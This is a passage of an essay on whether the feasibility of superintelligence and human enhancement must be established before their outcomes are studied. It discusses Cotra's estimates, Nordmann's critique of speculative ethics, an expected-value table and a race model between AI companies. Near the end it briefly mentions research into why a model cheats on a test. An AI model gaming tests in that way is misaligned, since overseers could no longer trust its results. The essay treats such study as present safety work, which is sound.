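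Cotra estimates how much more research labour it would take to double the pace of progress. Progress comes from more computing as well as better algorithms, so if only the algorithms sped up, they would have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, doubling the labour speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of only the square root of two, so labour would have to grow by the square of the speed-up, or a factor of about four to nine. Allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, she estimates that labour would have to grow roughly tenfold.

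Anthropic's staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which agrees with Cotra's figure. But METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and had found in previous research that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Cotra's figure also rests on several rough assumptions, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

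The doubling may have another cause. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards) that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Large-scale reinforcement learning could explain both one-time speedups if Anthropic adopted it later than OpenAI did.

A second acceleration at the same company would help separate the two explanations. If better models keep speeding up the research that produces better models, the pace should rise repeatedly, unless ideas become harder to find just as quickly. If the cause was a new training method, the pace should rise once and then hold steady. Repeated rises would support the proportionality thesis in a way that Chalmers's example of Turing could not, though neither outcome would show how high ability can go.

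### What a plateau would look like

A flat stretch on one graph isn't enough to show that AI has reached a limit. OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, but reinforcement learning brought gains during that time, and the loss then fell sharply.

Test scores can also stop rising while models are still improving, because no model can score above 100 percent. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's latest review, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow. Progress could also slow for ordinary reasons, such as investors refusing to pay for more chips.

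A plateau in the performance of AI models would be convincing only if it appeared at several companies while effective compute was still growing about tenfold a year, and continued when they changed their methods. It would also have to appear on tasks that can be made harder without limit and whose answers a program can check. If models stopped improving at writing essays but kept improving at mathematics, the most likely cause would be their dependence on people to judge the essays.

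OpenAI's list of 4,000 problems could serve as such a test, since its model left more than 3,600 of them unsolved. If effective compute grew a hundredfold over two years and new models solved hardly any more, the remaining problems might just be too hard for anyone, and some may have no proof. It would be stronger evidence of a limit on machines if human mathematicians kept solving problems from the list that the machines could not, even with far more computing and many more attempts.

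## Whether feasibility must be settled before outcomes are discussed

People who disagree about whether to settle feasibility first mostly disagree about whether it is worse to think about outcomes too early or too late. Billy Brown wrote in 1999 that the outcome depends on "questions about natural law", and if so, it may be sensible to answer those questions first. Years of work on controlling superintelligent machines would be wasted if nobody could ever build one. But evidence about feasibility comes in slowly, and there might be no conclusive proof that such a machine is possible until someone builds it.

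### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised a way of arguing that he found in debates about nanotechnology and human enhancement. It begins with a technology that might exist one day and ends with a problem that needs attention now. For example, if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was as bad as murder. People who argue this way then drop the "if" and conclude that anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder. They thereby turn a remote possibility into a duty to support the research.

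Nordmann also distinguishes what is physically possible, meaning that no law of nature forbids it, from what is technically possible, meaning that people can build it. The energy limits on computing, for instance, show only that machines far larger than a brain are physically possible.

One of Nordmann's examples can now be checked. In 2002, paralysed patients could use their brain signals to spell out words at 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they had reached 40 bits a minute, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that progress at a similar rate might bring them to the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that there was no good reason to expect the rate to continue. The forecast was too optimistic, since even the speech implant of 2024 reached only about a fifth of normal speed, but a forecast that ignored the trend would have been less accurate.

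Nordmann contrasts such forecasts with the debate about global warming. He says people in that debate first made sure that the danger was real and then looked for ways to stop it, and that nobody called for an ethics of life under water. The comparison only partly supports his argument, because estimates of what warming would do to coasts and harvests are a large part of the reason for cutting emissions. People therefore had to study the outcomes while they were still establishing the trend.

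Nordmann's main example from AI is a 2006 essay by Nick Bostrom. Bostrom wrote that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption", and that people should therefore consider the possibility of building it within 50 years. Nordmann thought this reversed the burden of proof, because being unable to rule something out is no reason to expect it. He is right about that, but Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, which requires much less evidence.

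Dale Carrico, who has taught rhetoric at Berkeley, objects on more political grounds. Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, calls it "fundamentally undemocratic" to believe that technology will become god-like or make people god-like, and thinks that such hopes distract from how real technologies could free people. Carrico (2013), in *Futurological Discourses and Posthuman Terrains*, distinguishes progress, which people win through political struggles over particular technologies, from destiny, which happens to them, so voters would have nothing to decide about superintelligence if it were destiny.

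Proving that superintelligence is feasible wouldn't answer Carrico's complaint, because people can also talk about a feasible technology as destiny. A prediction's resemblance to religious hopes doesn't show that it is false, either. His complaint is a reason to discuss superintelligence as something people can choose or refuse, and they can discuss it that way before they know whether it is possible.

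### What else people could be studying

Nordmann calls ethical concern a scarce resource. Time spent debating imaginary mind-reading machines can't be spent on deep-brain stimulation, which already helps people with tremors or severe depression and can also change their moods.

Two years later, Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted more than 100 papers and reports on the ethics of nanotechnology and thought too many were speculative. One book's editors had argued that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignores the value of what ethicists could have studied instead. They added that ethical debate makes a technology seem more credible, which is one reason its boldest promoters are often the first to call for such debate.

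There is some evidence that discussion of human enhancement is still loosely connected to science. Żuradzki, Bystranowski and Dranseika (2025), in *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, used software to select 1,360 papers on enhancement and related subjects from seven leading bioethics journals, then traced almost 11,000 of their references. Nearly half were to journals in science and engineering, but the researchers found no strong sign that recent discoveries had influenced the debate. Citations are an indirect measure of influence, and the sample included papers on related subjects such as reviving extinct species.

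David Thorstad draws similar conclusions about AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He thinks that belief in an intelligence explosion helped move charitable money from global health to AI risk. He argues that if people became less confident in an explosion, some policies would be less urgent, such as the windfall clause, an agreement that AI companies will share any extreme profits.

Thorstad also gives two reasons why it might be better to leave some work on AI risk until later. Safety methods designed for today's AI may not suit whatever replaces it, just as methods for the rule-based programs of the past would be largely useless for neural networks. Later generations will also know more, have more money and, with luck, have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty. Both reasons assume that dangerous AI is a long way off. They get weaker as AI improves, even if Thorstad is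 right that the improvement won't keep accelerating.

### Reasons not to wait

Chalmers argued in 2010 that if there is "even a small chance" of an intelligence explosion, people would do well to think about what forms it might take and whether they could influence the result. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half.

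The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008, arguing that if ethicists avoided speculative scenarios, scientific progress would have no ethical guidance, since researchers must choose what to work on before they know where it will lead. She added that a sufficiently terrible outcome can be worth preparing for even if it is very unlikely. In her view, people should put their effort where it does the most good, whether or not the scenarios are speculative. Nordmann also wants people to use their attention well, but he and Roache disagree about whether considering a remote possibility can ever be the best use of it.

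The writer Damien Broderick had given a more urgent reason in Hanson's 1998 debate. He called the singularity "the Spike" and warned that people might postpone analysing the path to it because it seemed too frightening or too silly. If they did, he wrote, "we'll lose the chance to keep our hands on the reins".

Ethics has often followed technology without disaster. The New Atlantis' *Nanoethics as a Discipline?* points out that bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, long after the medical practices it examined. That order works if the first uses do limited harm and people can stop, but not if the only way to test whether something is feasible is to do it. For example, He Jiankui showed that edited embryos could become living children when he produced such children in 2018.

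Superintelligence could be similar. People could also decide not to build it, and they can't decide that sensibly without studying the outcomes first.

Those who want to settle feasibility first might answer that it logically comes before outcomes. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, say that whether advanced AI will transform society is "analytically prior" to whether it will do good or harm, and complain that people often skip the first question. They cite UN Secretary-General António Guterres's response to a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Guterres presented the warning as the view of the experts, although experts disagreed about whether AI would transform society at all. The complaint is fair, but a question that comes first logically need not be answered first. For example, engineers can calculate which villages a dam would flood if it broke without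 knowing whether it ever will.

### When early study pays

A simple calculation can show when it is better to start early. Suppose a foundation can study a technology's outcomes now, or wait until it is clear that the technology is feasible. The expected values of the two choices are

start now = p × B − c

wait = p × (B × w/n − c)

Here p is the chance that the technology will arrive, B is what full preparation would save if it did, and c is the cost of the study. Full preparation takes n years, and w is the number of years between clear proof of feasibility and the technology's arrival. A foundation that waits for that proof has time for only w/n of the preparation, or all of it if w is at least n, but it pays nothing if the technology turns out to be impossible.

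In the first row below, p is 5 percent, B is $1 billion, c is $10 million, n is 20 years and w is 5 years. Each other row changes one thing. All the numbers are invented.

| Case | Start now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $40 million | $12 million |
| Preparation takes only 5 years | $40 million | $49.5 million |
| The study costs $60 million | −$10 million | $9.5 million |
| Preparation saves only $100 million | −$5 million | $0.75 million |
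| The chance is only 1 percent | $0 | $2.4 million |
| Half of the early work proves irrelevant | $15 million | $12 million |

Starting early is better when the study takes few resources, preparation takes a long time and the stakes are high. The last row represents Thorstad's worry that early work may not suit later technology. With these numbers, starting early is still better if at least 44 percent of the early study stays useful.

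The foundation must also consider what else it could do with the money, as Nordmann and Rip insist. Starting now costs $10 million and brings an expected $50 million in benefits, or five dollars for every dollar spent. If a malaria programme brought eight dollars for every dollar spent, the foundation should fund that first.

Early study must also be able to discover something useful. Bostrom made this point in the 1998 debate, in reply to the claim that nobody can know anything about the world after a singularity. If that were true, he wrote, people would have no reason to try to steer towards a good one, because they couldn't tell what their actions would lead to.

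### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Calculations like this seem to have the absurd consequence that anyone could justify anything by claiming that the stakes are large enough. Suppose a stranger says that 10^20 future people will die unless you pay for his project. Even if you think there is only one chance in 10^18 that he is right, the expected loss is 100 lives, so by this calculation you should pay.

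One answer is that a probability has to come from evidence. The stranger's number means only that his story can't be ruled out, which is the kind of reasoning Nordmann objected to. The action also has to be more likely to help than to harm. When the chances are this small, nobody can tell whether paying the stranger would prevent the disaster or cause it, and if the two are equally likely, the expected benefit is zero.

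Even with these answers, philosophers still disagree about what to do when a tiny probability is well supported, but the case for studying superintelligence doesn't depend on resolving that. The first row of the table reaches its result without astronomical numbers, using a 5 percent chance and a benefit of $1 billion. An argument of this kind can be checked by testing whether it still works with stakes no larger than those of an ordinary disaster. If it works only when trillions of future lives go into the calculation, the evidence for the probability deserves much closer examination.

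### Feasible by which route, in which field, and how far?

Feasibility is several questions, though people who want it settled before outcomes are discussed treat it as a single yes-or-no question. Enhancement can be shown to work by one route, in one field or up to one level while the rest stays open. For example, machines are far better than the best people at chess, but in the summer of 2026 they were only level with professional forecasters at forecasting. Choosing embryos might add a few IQ points, but we would still know little about whether anyone could add a hundred.

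An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School proposes a rule that fits this better: the more someone must speculate about a technology's features, the more they should stick to theory and avoid practical recommendations. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, similarly finds unrealistic examples easier to justify in basic moral philosophy than in applied ethics. The table applies the idea to enhancement.

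| State of the evidence | Example in late 2026 | Work that makes sense |
|---|---|---|
| It is happening | AI proves theorems that mathematicians could not, and a company sells IQ predictions for embryos | Detailed rules, safety checks and decisions about access |
| The trend points towards it, but nobody knows how far it will go | AI does a growing share of AI research | Preparation that takes years, and tests for early warning signs |
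| Physics seems to allow it, but nobody has a method | A person far more intelligent than anyone alive | Cheap, general work on what would be acceptable |
| Nobody knows whether it makes sense | A mind with thoughts that people could never understand | Philosophy |

The rule has an exception. If an experiment could do permanent harm the first time anyone tries it, people need practical rules before they know exactly how it would work. Those rules can be as simple as requiring permission first.

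Even the most speculative work can be useful if people are honest about what it is. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, imagine, for example, a future in which parents can genetically enhance their children. Enhancement would require IVF, so the exercise draws attention to how few people can get IVF today, which matters even if enhancement never arrives. Johnson and Romanis ask researchers to say what value their speculation has and not to write as though technology alone determines the future. Nordmann similarly has no objection to people using imaginary technologies to learn about themselves, as long as they don't mistake the exercise for a forecast.

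### Does calling AI inevitable help to bring it about?

A prediction can help to fulfil itself. Nordmann notes that Moore's law came true partly because chip companies planned around it. But they could not have kept up the pace if smaller transistors had been physically impossible. Belief can attract money and talent to a goal and so help people reach it sooner, but only if the goal is feasible.

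Fisher and Severini describe how this could work with AI. People who believe that transformative AI is coming have a strong reason to build it first, and their competition then speeds it up. Suppose each of two companies values the possible results like this:

- Neither company builds the machine: 10 points.
- It builds the machine and its rival doesn't: 6 points.
- Both build it: 4 points.
- Only its rival builds it: 1 point.

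Each company's first choice is for nobody to build the machine. If a company sees a 30 percent chance that its rival will build, it expects 7.3 points from holding back and 5.4 from building, so it holds back. If it sees an 80 percent chance, it expects 2.8 from holding back and 4.4 from building, so it builds. It switches to building at about 57 percent. If each company thinks the other is certain to build, both will build, even though both would have preferred that neither did.

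Talk of inevitability is therefore most harmful when developers would hold back if they trusted each other to do the same. It matters much less if each company wants to build no matter what the others do, because more trust wouldn't change that, and rules or different incentives would be needed. But Broderick quoted the researcher Anders Sandberg's worry that people who see the singularity as inevitable will feel helpless, and people who feel helpless are unlikely to demand those rules.

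Warnings can have a similar effect to promises, since people can learn from either that the technology would be powerful. People worried about the dangers of advanced AI helped to found both OpenAI and Anthropic, which now compete to build it. The earlier calculation leaves this possible harm of early discussion out of c. This is a reason to discuss superintelligence carefully, for instance by making clear that it may not be possible, but avoiding the subject would leave it to people with a commercial interest in it.

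A feasible technology isn't inevitable. Scientists first cloned a mammal from an adult cell in 1996, and thirty years later there is still no confirmed birth of a cloned human. But cloning a person would bring its makers little profit or power, so similar restraint would be much harder to achieve with AI.

### Machines and people in late 2026

Nordmann called the prospect of human-level AI within 50 years "incredible". Less than twenty years later, machines have proved conjectures that the best mathematicians had failed to prove, and AI companies measure how much of their own research their models lead. Nordmann also proposed recognising reasonable extrapolations by asking whether people are already funding research based on them. The prospect of AI that surpasses people easily passes that test. His demand for credibility was fair, but it is no longer a reason to put off discussing what such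 machines would do.

It is still a good reply to more specific claims. Anyone whose plan makes sense only if AI goes from human level to superintelligence within days should explain why they expect that. Many other plans don't depend on such a claim. Independent checks on AI research, for example, would be useful even if no machine ever thought better than the best human.

Studying future AI also takes less attention away from present problems than it once did. In 2007, someone who studied superintelligent machines had none to examine and was neglecting problems that already existed. Now a researcher who investigates why a model cheats on a test is working on a present problem and perhaps a future one, although Thorstad may be right that some of the results won't carry over to later kinds of AI.

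The demand to settle feasibility first applies much more strongly to human enhancement than to machines. Nordmann doubted that brain implants would ever be a practical enhancement for healthy people, and so far none has made a healthy person more intelligent. The most pressing questions, such as how accurate IQ predictions for embryos are and who can afford them, are about products that companies already sell.

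There would also be more warning, because a child born with abilities far beyond anyone else's would need perhaps twenty years to grow up and start work. In the calculation above, w would then be at least as long as n, so waiting would do little harm. This doesn't apply to the decision to create that child. Nobody can undo a failed experiment on a person, so people have to decide whether to allow the first attempt before they know whether it would succeed.
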